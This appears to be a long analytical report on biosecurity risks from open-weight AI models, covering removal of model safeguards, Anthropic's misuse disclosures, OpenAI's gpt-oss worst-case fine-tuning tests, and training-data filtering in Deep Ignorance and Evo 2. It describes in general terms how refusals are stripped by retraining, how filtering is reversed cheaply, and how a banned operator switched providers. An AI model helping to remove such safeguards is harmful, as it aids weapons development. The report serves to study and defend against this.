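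Guerra's team at RAND has tested several open-weight models and found their capabilities quite close to those of the leading closed ones. Removing their safeguards was cheap and, in her words, "pretty trivial". She concluded that many capable groups could obtain a strong model and stop it refusing. She added that getting information out of a model is one small step towards an attack, and that her team's tests show the risk only at one point in time, while nobody can measure the whole of it.

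Some users would have few safeguards to remove. In *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested how often models refuse dangerous questions about biology. The most cautious model refused nearly all of them, but the best open-weight model refused fewer than half.

Developers of open-weight models also seem to do little of the testing that would show how much this matters. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) proposes four kinds of evaluation for the particular risks of public weights, and reviews 37 families of models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. One family met all four standards, and most met none. The researchers set these standards themselves, so a model that falls short isn't necessarily dangerous, but outsiders have little evidence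 for judging its risk.

### What Anthropic saw on its own servers

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published in September 2026, includes five cases in which researchers used Claude for work that could support the development of biological weapons. These cases are evidence of actual use, whereas experiments and tests show what people could do with a model. Anthropic believes it is the first to publish such evidence about its own service. It withheld the names of the researchers, institutions and countries, and it does not claim that anyone intended harm.

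| Subject of the research | What the user wanted from Claude | What the safeguards did |
|---|---|---|
| Changes that could make a mosquito-borne virus more dangerous | Help with a grant application, and later with editing research papers | Blocked the application, but not the later editing |
| How bird flu adapts to mammals | Planning, data analysis and editing over several weeks | Confined the user to Anthropic's weakest models |
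| How poxviruses escape the immune system | A complete grant application, drafted in about an hour | Allowed it, because the stated aim was to weaken the virus |
| Animal venoms | A catalogue, and software to design new molecules, mainly for medicines | Mostly allowed it |
| Redesigned toxins | Computer modelling and progress reports for a national programme | Mostly allowed it |

Unlike the beginners in the laboratory, these users were working scientists, and several had links to state programmes. In the bird flu case, Anthropic judged that Claude's help was mostly clerical. The disclosure is therefore poor evidence about novices. Anthropic presents it as a sign of interest from states rather than of an imminent attack.

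The context of a request often revealed more than its subject. The first case looked more serious once Anthropic noticed that a supposedly civilian project would take place at a military institute. Investigators then found that the request came through a service with dozens of customers in the life sciences. In the toxin case, the user told Claude to keep the descriptions in the progress reports vague. A classifier that judges one message at a time would probably miss these clues, but a provider that keeps records can connect them. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states, it found about 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

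Monitoring did not stop the work for long. In the first case, Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days. The service also began using other companies' models for requests that Claude would refuse, so one provider's caution has limited effect while others are more permissive.

If the model had been open-weight, its developer would not have seen any of this. CBS News made the same point about the disclosure. In another case in Anthropic's report, about electronic warfare rather than biology, the user ran a second model on an internal network alongside Claude, and Anthropic could observe only what passed through its own service.

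Anthropic has a commercial interest in concluding that powerful models need a provider that monitors their use, and outsiders cannot check its cases because the names are removed. But the company also disclosed unflattering facts, including how much its classifiers let through and how quickly a banned operator returned. It concluded that filters cannot separate medicine from weapons work in such technical fields, and that only verified users should have access to the most advanced biological capabilities. Andy Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense, also wanted to limit such tools to trusted researchers, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* (2026).

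### Controlling the DNA instead

Someone who wants to build a virus from its genetic sequence needs DNA as well as instructions. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each requested sequence with a list of dangerous ones and check who the customer is. If either looks wrong, they can ask questions or refuse the order. Like the controls on chemical ingredients, this check works whichever model the customer used.

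Screening orders also interferes less with legitimate work than removing biology from a model does. A student who asks a model how viruses evolve never encounters the screening, and a vaccine laboratory can explain its order.

*Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that screening against fixed lists will not be enough once people can easily design new organisms. It describes that ability as well beyond current AI systems but possibly closer than it seems, and recommends that Congress fund the government's standards agency as part of the response. The security publication War on the Rocks reports that a study in the journal *Science* found weaknesses in existing screening when researchers used AI tools to design proteins. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* also names the evasion of screening as a near-term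 priority, along with laboratory machines that let users make DNA themselves.

Screening also does not cover a person who takes a pathogen from nature or steals it from a laboratory, because that person has no need to order its DNA. The American rule in the 2025 action plan applies to institutions that receive federal research money, which an attacker may not have.

Screening needs to improve because of these gaps, but it is still useful. A beginner who cannot assemble DNA with a full laboratory and eight weeks to practise is unlikely to find an easy way around a competent supplier's checks. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development and Use* (2026), which ranks possible safeguards, lists among its priorities better enforcement of existing controls on materials and equipment, and checks of digital records before anyone makes the DNA.

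### Several layers, for different attackers

*Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* (Guerra et al., RAND, 2026) recommends nine such measures, meant to work together. Three would restrict dangerous information and AI tools, partly through safeguards for openly released models. One would widen the screening of products and customers. Two would detect misuse by monitoring how people use AI models and by sharing warning signs between companies and governments. The other three aim to deter attacks through early warning, a fast response to outbreaks, and better ways to identify who was responsible.

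Several kinds of safeguard are useful because attackers differ. A person working alone might give up if a model refuses to help or a supplier turns down an order. A state with its own scientists would not, and Guerra says that model safeguards by themselves "won't slow down a sophisticated state with a bioweapons program". But a state might hesitate if it expected others to trace the attack and contain the outbreak.

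Sharing warning signs matters because each company sees only part of an attacker's activity. An attacker might question several models and approach several suppliers, and each contact could look innocent. Homeland Security Newswire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*, a summary of the report, explains that the pattern appears only when someone collects the signals in one place, which no single company can do. If the attacker uses an open-weight model, the signals can come only from orders and purchases.

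RAND admits that some of these measures will take years to build and that several would work poorly if the United States acted alone. Such measures also hinder science. In Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), Guerra says that most of the dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed, but she worries about biological data and specialised design tools that universities publish freely. She suggests several tiers of access, so that legitimate scientists could still use the most sensitive data. Some human genome data is already available only to researchers who show who they are and why they need it.

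*ABC-Bench* (2026), which tests how well AI agents carry out biological tasks, applies the same idea to models. It suggests that developers suppress any ability to defeat DNA screening in all models, and offer abilities such as programming laboratory robots in tiers that depend on who the user is. An open-weight developer could follow this advice only by leaving the restricted abilities out of the weights it publishes.

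## Testing before release: gpt-oss

On August 5, 2025, OpenAI published the weights of two language models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. The larger one runs on a single high-end graphics processor, and the smaller one needs only 16 gigabytes of memory. Because OpenAI could not withdraw the models after release, it tried before release to make the larger one dangerous and measured how dangerous it became. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes the experiment, and OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives the company's conclusions.

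### Judging a model by what it can become

Developers of open-weight models had usually reported how often the finished model refused dangerous requests. Wallace and colleagues object that this measures only the published version, which a determined attacker can retrain. In one of their tests, the model has to write long answers about the stages of making a biological threat. The published gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer. A version that OpenAI had retrained scored higher than human experts, who scored about 20%.

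British law similarly treats an imitation gun as a firearm if someone could convert it to fire live rounds without special skill or tools, even if it is harmless as sold. With a model, though, the ordinary user's skill matters much less, because an expert can convert it once and share the result. People had already published "uncensored" versions of many open-weight models by 2025.

OpenAI assumed that an attacker would be a technical team with good training software, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. This team could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch, but it could extensively retrain a finished one. To simulate such an attack, OpenAI made a version of gpt-oss that almost never refused requests, then tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and, separately, in cyberattacks. It did not do the same for AI research, the other danger in its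 policy, because gpt-oss was far from the threshold there and a little extra training seemed unlikely to close the gap.

OpenAI wanted to know whether such an attacker could make gpt-oss reach the company's High threshold. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help towards creating a known biological threat, beyond what they could get elsewhere. The attacker and the novice need not be the same person. OpenAI also asked whether releasing gpt-oss would noticeably advance what people could do with open-weight models, even if the model stayed below High.

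### The comparison groups

To judge whether gpt-oss reached the High threshold, OpenAI mainly compared it with o3, a closed model it had already rated below High. If gpt-oss was less capable than o3, it was below the threshold too. This reasoning holds only if the tests were reliable and o3 really was below High. In biology, o3 was probably not far below the threshold, because in July 2025 OpenAI had begun to treat a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High.

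For biology, the researchers used a version of o3 that did not refuse requests, to simulate the access of someone who had got around its safeguards. For cyberattack, they used the ordinary version, which refused only 0.7% of the time.

To test whether gpt-oss would add to the risk from existing open models (its marginal risk), OpenAI compared it with three models from Chinese developers: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. OpenAI gave gpt-oss extra training and web access, but did not retrain the other models and mostly tested them without the web. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison therefore underestimates what the other models could do with further training. This errs on the side of caution, because it makes gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison.

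### Results in biology

The retrained model came closer to human experts on some of the four main tests than on others. A "strong expert" here is one who scored better than about four in five of the other experts.

| Test | Human experts | The retrained gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| Long answers about making a biological threat | About 20% | Above the experts, and about level with the other open models |
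| Multiple choice on little-known practical details | 80% for the experts' most common answers | Below the experts, one point above o3, and about level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA: correcting errors in published laboratory procedures | 54% for a strong expert | Below the experts and o3, slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| TroubleshootingBench: correcting errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% for a strong expert | Below the experts and o3, but clearly above the other open models |

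The model was good at answering questions in writing but much weaker at working out why an experiment had gone wrong. On ProtocolQA, every model scored below the median expert's 42%. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement from retraining to the loss of refusals and to web browsing, and less of it to the extra biological material.

The one-point lead over o3 is too small to mean much. OpenAI tested the release version for its model card and found o3 still ahead. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's thesis from Tsinghua University, puts the gap at 1.2 points, so the two models were about equal on that test.

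SecureBio ran four further tests. On average, the retrained gpt-oss performed about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web access. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out too late for SecureBio to include, so OpenAI ran its own comparison with gpt-oss and found them competitive on biological tests. OpenAI then concluded that gpt-oss did not significantly advance open models.

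A model's assessed marginal risk can depend heavily on when the assessment is made. Compared with DeepSeek R1 alone, gpt-oss had a modest lead. A few weeks later, two rivals had released their own models and most of that lead had disappeared, although gpt-oss was as capable as before.

Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of new biological capability to what open models offered, without advancing it significantly. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, reviewed the experiment and agreed that even the retrained model did not reach High.

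### Results in cybersecurity

OpenAI tested hacking ability with puzzles from past competitions and five practice networks. On professional-level puzzles, where a model passed if any of 12 attempts succeeded, the retrained gpt-oss scored 3 percentage points below o3. Its improvement over the original gpt-oss was within the margin of error. None of the models, including o3, completed an attack on any of the practice networks without hints.

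Retraining achieved little here partly because the original model had no refusals to remove on the cyber tests. Web access hardly helped either. The model did not try to browse in 74% of cases, and browsing produced something useful in only 4%. Most of its failures were general ones, such as misjudging how long a command would take, mishandling its tools or giving up too soon on a promising approach.

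That explanation is less reassuring than the scores. If a model fails at hacking because it is bad at long tasks in general, it is likely to get better at hacking as developers improve its general ability, which they all want to do for commercial reasons.

The researchers also estimated how repeated attempts would improve gpt-oss's results. If each attempt at a puzzle had an independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be 1 − (1 − p)^k. But a model tends to repeat its mistakes, so they replaced k with k^α, where α adjusts for the similarity between attempts. From the fitted curve, they estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. An intruder on a live network would probably set off an alarm long before making that many attempts, but someone looking for flaws in a downloaded copy of open-source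 software could fail hundreds of times in private.

### Whether this was the worst case

OpenAI wrote that its cyber results "likely represent lower bounds on model capability", so an attacker might do better than its "worst-case" tests. Wallace and colleagues list several possible shortcomings. Their training material was fairly small and lacked, among other things, real, previously unknown software flaws. They also used simple tools, although other researchers had improved models' hacking by splitting the work among several AI agents.

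The researchers also did not restore the biological material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. They found that gpt-oss performed about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose developers had not reduced its biological data in the same way. They took this as a sign that restoring the material might not bring quick gains.

The budget OpenAI assumed for the attacker also limited its test. METR (2025), a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains gpt-oss heavily for its own work and then publishes the improved weights. OpenAI's scenario did not cover this case. It also could not cover training methods developed in later years, which will work on any saved copy of the 2025 weights.

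Other features of the experiment probably exaggerated the danger. Few attackers in 2025 had training software as good as OpenAI's, and the biology tests used written questions. The Boston trial later found that beginners with strong models still mostly failed in the laboratory. The experiment gave a good estimate of how high a capable attacker could get gpt-oss to score in 2025, but not an upper limit on the harm.

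No amount of testing could have proved gpt-oss safe. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that tests can show a system to be dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". Even so, if testers seriously try to bring out a model's dangerous abilities and find few, that is much better evidence of safety than a test of whether it refuses harmful requests.

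### What the outside reviewers said

OpenAI ran the experiment on a model it wanted to release, so outside criticism mattered. It showed an early draft and unpublished details to METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang. Together they made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers had marked as urgent. Among other changes, it added TroubleshootingBench, which uses procedures that are not available online, so a model could not have memorised them from there.

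METR made 17 of the recommendations and judged that OpenAI had at least partly dealt with its six urgent ones. Its remaining complaint was that OpenAI had not published the score a model would need to cross the High threshold.

This mattered because o3 had already beaten the expert baselines on three of four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA, and outsiders could not tell whether a model that also beat the baseline on ProtocolQA would count as High. OpenAI first replied that it made a holistic judgement. It later told METR that it had registered thresholds internally in advance, but it did not share them or explain how it had chosen them.

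Another recommendation was to drop ProtocolQA from the decision because it covers real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI refused, saying the test measured something its others missed. That is a reasonable defence, but keeping the test also preserved some of the clearest evidence that the models were below the High threshold. The case no longer depended on that test alone, because o3 also fell short of the experts on the new TroubleshootingBench.

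METR's reviewers could propose only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 working days, and nobody asked them whether the company should publish the weights. The review therefore supports OpenAI's method more than its decision to release the weights. A nondisclosure agreement also required METR to submit its account of the review to OpenAI for approval. METR removed one reference to a confidential draft at OpenAI's request, and says that its conclusions did not change.

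### Code World Model and Beam

Two later reports also compare a new model with existing open-weight ones, but neither made the case in quite the same way as OpenAI.

| Model | Open-weight models used for comparison | Developer's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b (August 2025) | DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2, Qwen3 Thinking | A possible small gain in biology, no significant advance |
| Code World Model (report of May 2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3-Coder, gpt-oss-120b | At or below the existing level in biology, chemistry and cyber |
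| Beam (November 2026) | GLM-5.3, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, in chemistry | No material addition to chemical risk |

Meta assumed a much weaker attacker than OpenAI did for its Code World Model (CWM), someone who is not an expert in developing language models. It therefore tested the model without retraining it, though it said it planned to explore retraining later. OpenAI's choice of attacker was better for an open-weight release, because an expert can retrain a model like CWM and upload the result for amateurs to use.

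Meta also gave the models 12 private challenges that required them to turn a software flaw into a working attack. CWM and Llama 4 Maverick each solved one, while Qwen3-Coder and gpt-oss-120b each solved two. These results support Meta's claim that CWM was no better at hacking than the other models.

A model can add risk even if it is no more capable than its rivals. CWM has 32 billion parameters and Qwen3-Coder has 480 billion, so CWM needs far less memory and more people can run it. Wallace and colleagues mention ease of use among the factors that test scores leave out. Ease of use seems unlikely to matter much for CWM, given how poorly all four models did, but it would matter more for a small model that matched a dangerous large one.

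Beam, the first open-weight model from Reflection AI, has 501.3 billion parameters, far more than gpt-oss. Reflection AI reports that Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones. These figures are useful to a business that plans to run Beam unchanged, but OpenAI had found refusals to be inadequate evidence.

Reflection AI also tested Beam's capabilities and brought in outside testers, including the security firm Irregular to test its cyberattack capabilities. Reflection AI's claim about chemical risk depends partly on its choice of comparison models, all of which scored higher than Beam on the WMDP benchmark.

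The comparison models changed considerably in 15 months. OpenAI had to show that gpt-oss added little danger beyond that of models such as Kimi K2. Meta then used gpt-oss as part of the standard for judging CWM, and by the time of Beam the standard included Kimi K3. Once a developer has published a model, others can cite it as a reason their own release changes little. The least careful developer can also set the standard, because a model counts as part of the existing danger whether or not anyone tested it properly.

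### How small increases add up

Wallace and colleagues acknowledged this problem in their own argument, warning that a series of open-weight releases could gradually reach High or even Critical capability without an obvious jump in any one release.

For example, suppose that 1% of beginners who attempt some dangerous project succeed. Developers agree not to release an open-weight model that raises this rate by more than a tenth of its current level. If each new model raises the rate by the full amount allowed, the success rate after n releases is 1% × 1.1^n.

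| Release | Success rate | Increase over the previous release | Compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 1.00% | | |
| 1st | 1.10% | One tenth | 1.1 times |
| 4th | 1.46% | One tenth | 1.5 times |
| 8th | 2.14% | One tenth | 2.1 times |
| 12th | 3.14% | One tenth | 3.1 times |

If 1,000 people make the attempt each year, the expected number of successes rises from 10 to about 31. Each release adds fewer than three, so every developer could truthfully report that its own model made little difference.

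Developers could miss steps of this size. OpenAI scored its models on 52 questions from TroubleshootingBench, so each question is worth nearly two percentage points, and some of its other results had margins of error several points wide. When two models score "within noise" of each other, a real increase may go undetected, and many such increases may add up to a large one.

The example exaggerates in one respect, because a release increases this kind of danger only when it is better, cheaper or easier to misuse than what people already have, and many releases are not. If Meta's tests are right, CWM added almost no danger of this kind.

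Whether a score looks high or low can still depend on the baseline. Beam's WMDP chemistry score looks low beside GLM-5.3's, but it is higher than the early 2024 scores of all three open-weight models in the original WMDP study. According to Zhang, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cautions that comparisons of marginal risk can mislead because they need a shared baseline, which is often hard to establish.

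### A fixed baseline and other remedies

One remedy is for developers to compare every new model with a fixed baseline, such as the open-weight models available on a chosen date or a beginner who has only the internet. In the invented example, a limit of twice the original success rate would allow the seventh release, at 1.95%, and block the eighth.

The eighth developer could fairly object that, because the seventh model is already available, withholding the eighth would prevent only a small part of the danger. NTIA's test for restricting open weights relied on the same reasoning. But if every developer can make this argument, the limit will never stop anyone. A sensible compromise is to let developers argue from marginal risk only while the total risk is below the fixed limit. A fixed baseline would also show governments how much the danger had grown, which they need to know when deciding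 how strictly to screen DNA orders or how much to spend on defence.

Wallace and colleagues recommend considering absolute risk as well as marginal risk, and OpenAI's High threshold should not move just because a rival publishes a stronger model. But outsiders can't check whether it has moved while its details are secret. METR would prefer companies to publish their thresholds and keep them unchanged between releases. Because new tests sometimes make changes necessary, it suggests as a compromise that companies share any revised threshold with the public or outside reviewers before using it.

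Developers also need to agree on which attackers they are worried about. Zhang proposes that, before testing, they describe the attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Medical researchers register their plans before a trial for a similar reason, so that they can't change the question to fit the results. Zhang's proposal would have made the difference between Meta's test and OpenAI's obvious, though it would not have made Meta choose a stronger attacker.

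Retraining the comparison models in the same way as the new one would also help. OpenAI said it did not have the capacity to do this for every model. A government testing centre such as CAISI could do the work once and share the results with approved developers, which would be cheaper than having each company repeat it.

Better comparisons will be of little use if open-weight models become dangerous in absolute terms. Wallace and colleagues thought even small open-weight models might reach High if progress continued at a similar pace. They expected that safe releases would then require new methods, such as ways to stop users from retraining a model for particular tasks, as well as stronger defences against biological and cyber attacks.

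## Leaving biological data out of training: Deep Ignorance and Evo 2

OpenAI's experiment measured how dangerous others could make gpt-oss, but it did not make the model harder to misuse. The most durable safeguard a developer can build into published weights is data filtering, which means leaving chosen material out of the training data. Two projects from 2025 tried this in biology. *Deep Ignorance* filtered the text used to train a language model. The Arc Institute, a non-profit research centre in Palo Alto, California, left certain viruses out of the DNA it used to train a genome model called Evo 2.

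### Why ignorance lasts longer than refusal

If dangerous biological data is left out of training and the model never learns the information, attackers cannot extract it. Refusal training leaves the information in the model and trains the model not to reveal it. The provider of a closed model can block attempts to get around those refusals, but nobody guards a downloaded copy.

Research that *Deep Ignorance* quotes suggests why the promise is so easy to break. Fine-tuning tends to put a thin "wrapper" of new behaviour over abilities that remain underneath, so a little more training can bring them back. Earlier safeguards of this type gave way within a few hundred training steps, and sometimes within a few dozen. (In each step, the software reads a batch of text and adjusts the weights slightly.)

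If a model was trained without certain biological data, an attacker needs to have that data and train the model on it. This takes more computing than drawing out knowledge the model already has.

### How the researchers screened the text

*Deep Ignorance* came from EleutherAI, a non-profit that builds and studies open models, together with the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. The researchers used WMDP's biology questions to measure hazardous knowledge, and the 24,453 scientific papers that accompany those questions as examples of what to remove. Their training data contained more than 400 million documents, far too many for experts to read, so they screened it in two stages:

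1. A language model picked technical terms out of the papers to make a list of about 6,000. Simple software then searched every training document for those terms and approved any document that contained fewer than two. About 92% of the main training data passed.
2. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled examples, read the remaining documents and estimated how likely each was to contain the unwanted knowledge.

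Even when the researchers applied both stages to everything, the screening added less than 1% to the computing needed to train the model.

Deep Ignorance also tested two cruder filters. The strong filter skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more listed terms, which was 8.42% of the main training data and 9.36% of a smaller, higher-quality set used at the end of training. The weak filter treated the main data the same way but used both the term list and the classifier on the final set, where it removed 4.96%.

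Most of what these filters removed was probably harmless. Another version removed only the documents that the classifier rated more likely than not to contain the unwanted knowledge, which made up 0.94% of the main data. The strong filter removed about nine times as many documents.

### What the filtered models knew

The researchers trained each 6.9-billion-parameter model from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The models differed only in their training data.

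| Model | WMDP biology, multiple choice | WMDP biology, answers judged one at a time | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |

The multiple-choice column shows scores on the more robust set of 868 questions. The next column shows scores on a test in which the model rated each possible answer separately, so it could not compare the options and pick the one that looked most likely. Both filtered models scored about as well as random guessing on that test.

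Both models did better than chance on multiple choice. After the usual correction for guessing, the unfiltered model scored about 24% and the weakly filtered one about 12%. Either the filter had halved the model's knowledge on this measure or, as the researchers suspected, the models had learned some general tricks for multiple-choice tests.

Filtering hardly changed general ability. The weak filter even appeared to help, mainly because the model trained with it scored seven points higher at predicting the last word of a passage. Removing biology papers is unlikely to teach that skill, so the gain may well be chance. EleutherAI had expected more damage and concluded that developers should worry more about filtering too little than too much.

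However, these models were weak. Even the unfiltered one correctly answered only about half of the original WMDP biology questions, far fewer than GPT-4 had. A much larger model is trained on far more text, so it has more chances to learn from whatever a filter misses.

### How long the ignorance lasted

To simulate an attack, the researchers then trained the filtered models on the missing biology papers, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The models improved but still scored noticeably below the unfiltered one. According to *Deep Ignorance*, no earlier study had attacked an open-weight safeguard with so much training.

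For comparison, "Deep Ignorance" tested circuit breaking, which changes a finished model so that its processing breaks down on hazardous subjects, much as RMU does. A small amount of biology training undid it, and so did training on ordinary Wikipedia articles, which contained no hazardous biology. That is a serious weakness, because businesses routinely retrain open-weight models on their own documents. By contrast, the Wikipedia training did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of the hazardous subjects.

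Three hundred million tokens is only about 1/1,800 of the data the models were originally trained on. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that a single training run of this kind costs about $50, and that an attacker with a suitable dataset could reverse the safeguard for less than $100.

*Deep Ignorance* accepts that computing is cheap but argues that the dataset is the real obstacle. WMDP was expensive to produce, even though it covers only a fairly harmless substitute for weapons knowledge. Anyone assembling truly dangerous material would need experts to recognise it. This argument is good for a lone amateur but weaker for a state laboratory, which has such experts.

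### When the user supplies the information

A more basic limit of filtering is that a model can still use information it is given in a prompt. To test this, the researchers wrote 1,000 new biology questions and gave the models each one twice, with and without a summary of the paper that contained the answer. The filtered models did little better than guessing without the summary, but came close to the unfiltered model when they had it.

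This matters in practice because many people now connect models to search engines. Circuit breaking made the models worse at using the summaries, and combining it with filtering protected better than either alone. But none of the defences held up against someone who both retrained the model and supplied the information.

*Deep Ignorance* points out that a person who can find the right passage could read it themselves, so the model may add little. That is true of a single fact, but beginners in a laboratory also need help interpreting what they find and applying it to a failed experiment. A filtered model with good general ability might still provide that help.

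The same limit could be useful for closed models. A provider could offer everyone a model that lacks hazardous knowledge and connect it to a restricted library only for users it trusts.

The researchers also tried teaching the model false biology. They had another language model rewrite the papers with errors and mixed the results into the training data. This gave no clear benefit over filtering, and further training on the false papers often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that even false papers made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

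### What Evo 2 left out

Evo 2 was trained on DNA rather than text. By repeatedly predicting the next letter in a genetic sequence, it learned many of the regularities that evolution leaves in genomes. Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* (2025) reports that the training data came from more than 128,000 genomes and that the model can process a million letters at once. In tests on a gene linked to breast cancer, it distinguished harmless from potentially harmful mutations with over 90% accuracy.

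In February 2025, the Arc Institute published Evo 2's weights, code and training data. The larger version has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. By a common rule of thumb, that took roughly 2 × 10^24 operations, about twenty times the threshold for biological models in the 2023 executive order, which President Trump had revoked before the release.

Evo 2's training data excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes animals, plants and fungi, but included bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. The Arc Institute's announcement describes the exclusion more broadly, as covering pathogens that infect humans and other complex organisms, but the scientists' account refers only to viruses.

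Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, checked whether the exclusion had worked. The model predicted the genetic sequences of the excluded viruses poorly. Its scores for proteins from viruses that infect humans also did not correlate with laboratory measurements of the effects of mutations, although it did well on proteins from bacteria and humans.

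The scientists wanted this result, but it also makes Evo 2 little use to a public health laboratory trying to learn which mutations in a new strain matter. *Predicting the evolutionary and functional landscapes of viruses*, which presents a model built for virology, attributes the limited use of Evo and similar models in the field to a mixture of technical and biosafety problems.

ESM3-open, an open protein model, also left out viral data, but other developers have included it. *Extending protein language models to a viral genomic scale* describes models trained on data that includes human pathogens. It argues that the risk is much lower than with Evo because these models analyse sequences and do not write new ones. *Protein Set Transformer* describes another virus model and calls the danger low, partly because only 0.2% of its training viruses infect humans. These judgements may be reasonable,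 but they also show that leaving data out of Evo 2 does not keep it out of other models.

### Explaining and designing

A language model such as gpt-oss can explain a method, suggest why an experiment failed or plan the next stage of a project, so the main worry is that it will help people who lack training.

Evo 2 is a biological design model. Given a stretch of DNA, it continues the sequence, sometimes with a gene that does not exist in nature. The result is a meaningless string of letters to a person who cannot work in a laboratory. The worry is that a skilled group could use such a model to design something more dangerous than they could get from nature or existing methods.

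Turning a plausible sequence into a working organism is also difficult. ScienceBlog reports that scientists used an adapted version of Evo 2 to design 285 bacteriophages, and that 16 of them worked. This 5.6% success rate is remarkable for genomes that had never existed, but bacteriophage genomes are among the smallest there are, and the scientists also had to make and test the 269 that failed. Progress Educational Trust's *Evo 2 marks first year* adds that making long pieces of DNA and inserting them into living cells is slow and expensive.

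Design models could also make DNA orders harder to screen. *From prompts to genomes* notes that evidence based on similarity weakens as designs move further from anything in nature.

Filtering is in one respect easier for a design model than for a language model, because public databases label sequences by organism and a developer can define an exclusion such as "viruses that infect humans" fairly precisely. A developer filtering text has to judge whether a lecture, a news report or an exam question contains too much hazardous detail.

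### How far Evo 2's gap holds

An early follow-up study found that further training improved some of the abilities Evo 2 lacked. But nobody had trained an unfiltered Evo 2, so there was no way to tell how much of the gap between the filtered and unfiltered models had closed.

Maiwald and colleagues, several of them at the UK AI Security Institute, avoided this problem by training their own models with and without viral data. They used ESM-2, an older and smaller design for proteins, in sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters.

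Filtering worked selectively, and it worked better in larger models. As the models grew from the smallest size to the largest, they became better at predicting the effects of mutations. The filtered models got 99% of that improvement for non-viral proteins, but only 36% for viral ones. This partly answers the worry that a bigger model would learn the missing subject anyway. However, most of the loss came from one family of viruses, the retroviruses, and for some other families the filter made almost no difference to predictions about mutations.

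Further training reversed the protection, restoring nearly all of the lost performance for less than $80 even in the largest model. The cost rose with model size, so it might become a real obstacle for much larger models. Evo 2's larger version has 13 times as many parameters as the largest model in the study and reads DNA instead of proteins, so the $80 figure does not apply to it directly.

The argument *Deep Ignorance* could make, that an attacker would struggle to find the right texts, mostly fails here because viral sequences are in public databases. Maiwald and colleagues withheld their models, filtered data and retraining code. They concluded that filtering alone is not a robust safeguard and that controlling access to the models or the data may also be necessary.

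### Grading the data by risk

If attackers can undo filtering with public data, one response is to stop making the most dangerous data public. Such proposals would sort biological data into tiers by how much it could add to a model's harmful abilities. Ordinary data would stay open, and only vetted scientists could use the top tier. Steph Guerra of RAND suggested tiers like these, and Bloomfield and colleagues proposed controls on pathogen data in 2026.

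Maiwald and colleagues provide some evidence that this could work. They sorted viral proteins into nested groups, from all viruses down to those that infect humans and then to particular pathogens of concern, and left different groups out of the training data of different models. In a model with 650 million parameters, the loss of ability was largely confined to the virus families they had left out. Training on the other families did not make up for the missing ones.

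A small top level might be enough, which would leave nearly all biological data unrestricted. Removing the viruses that infect humans took out 0.11% of the protein entries. Removing all viruses and their close relatives took out 4.8%, about 42 times as much, but increased the effect on viral proteins by only about 60%.

Existing data is hard to restrict because people have already copied it, and the copies are as hard to recall as published weights. Restrictions make more sense for data that scientists have yet to produce, particularly new measurements of what makes a pathogen more dangerous. The restrictions would also have to cover many countries, since data withheld in one country could still appear in a database in another.

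*The time window before biological AI spreads* warns that keeping training data secret makes it hard for outsiders to judge what a model can do. Independent testers would therefore need access to data at the restricted level too.

### Why chemistry and cyber are harder

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) compare the evidence so far in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. Filtering seems to work best when a developer removes a whole field of science or engineering from the training data, and less well when the target is a narrow topic or a general tendency such as rudeness.

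*Deep Ignorance* suggests that filtering works better for virology than for toxicity because virology depends on precise facts that appear in a small share of documents. A model that is not trained on those documents does not learn the facts, but it needs no special facts to be rude. Some models trained without toxic text have been easier to provoke into toxic replies, possibly because they had not learned to recognise toxicity.

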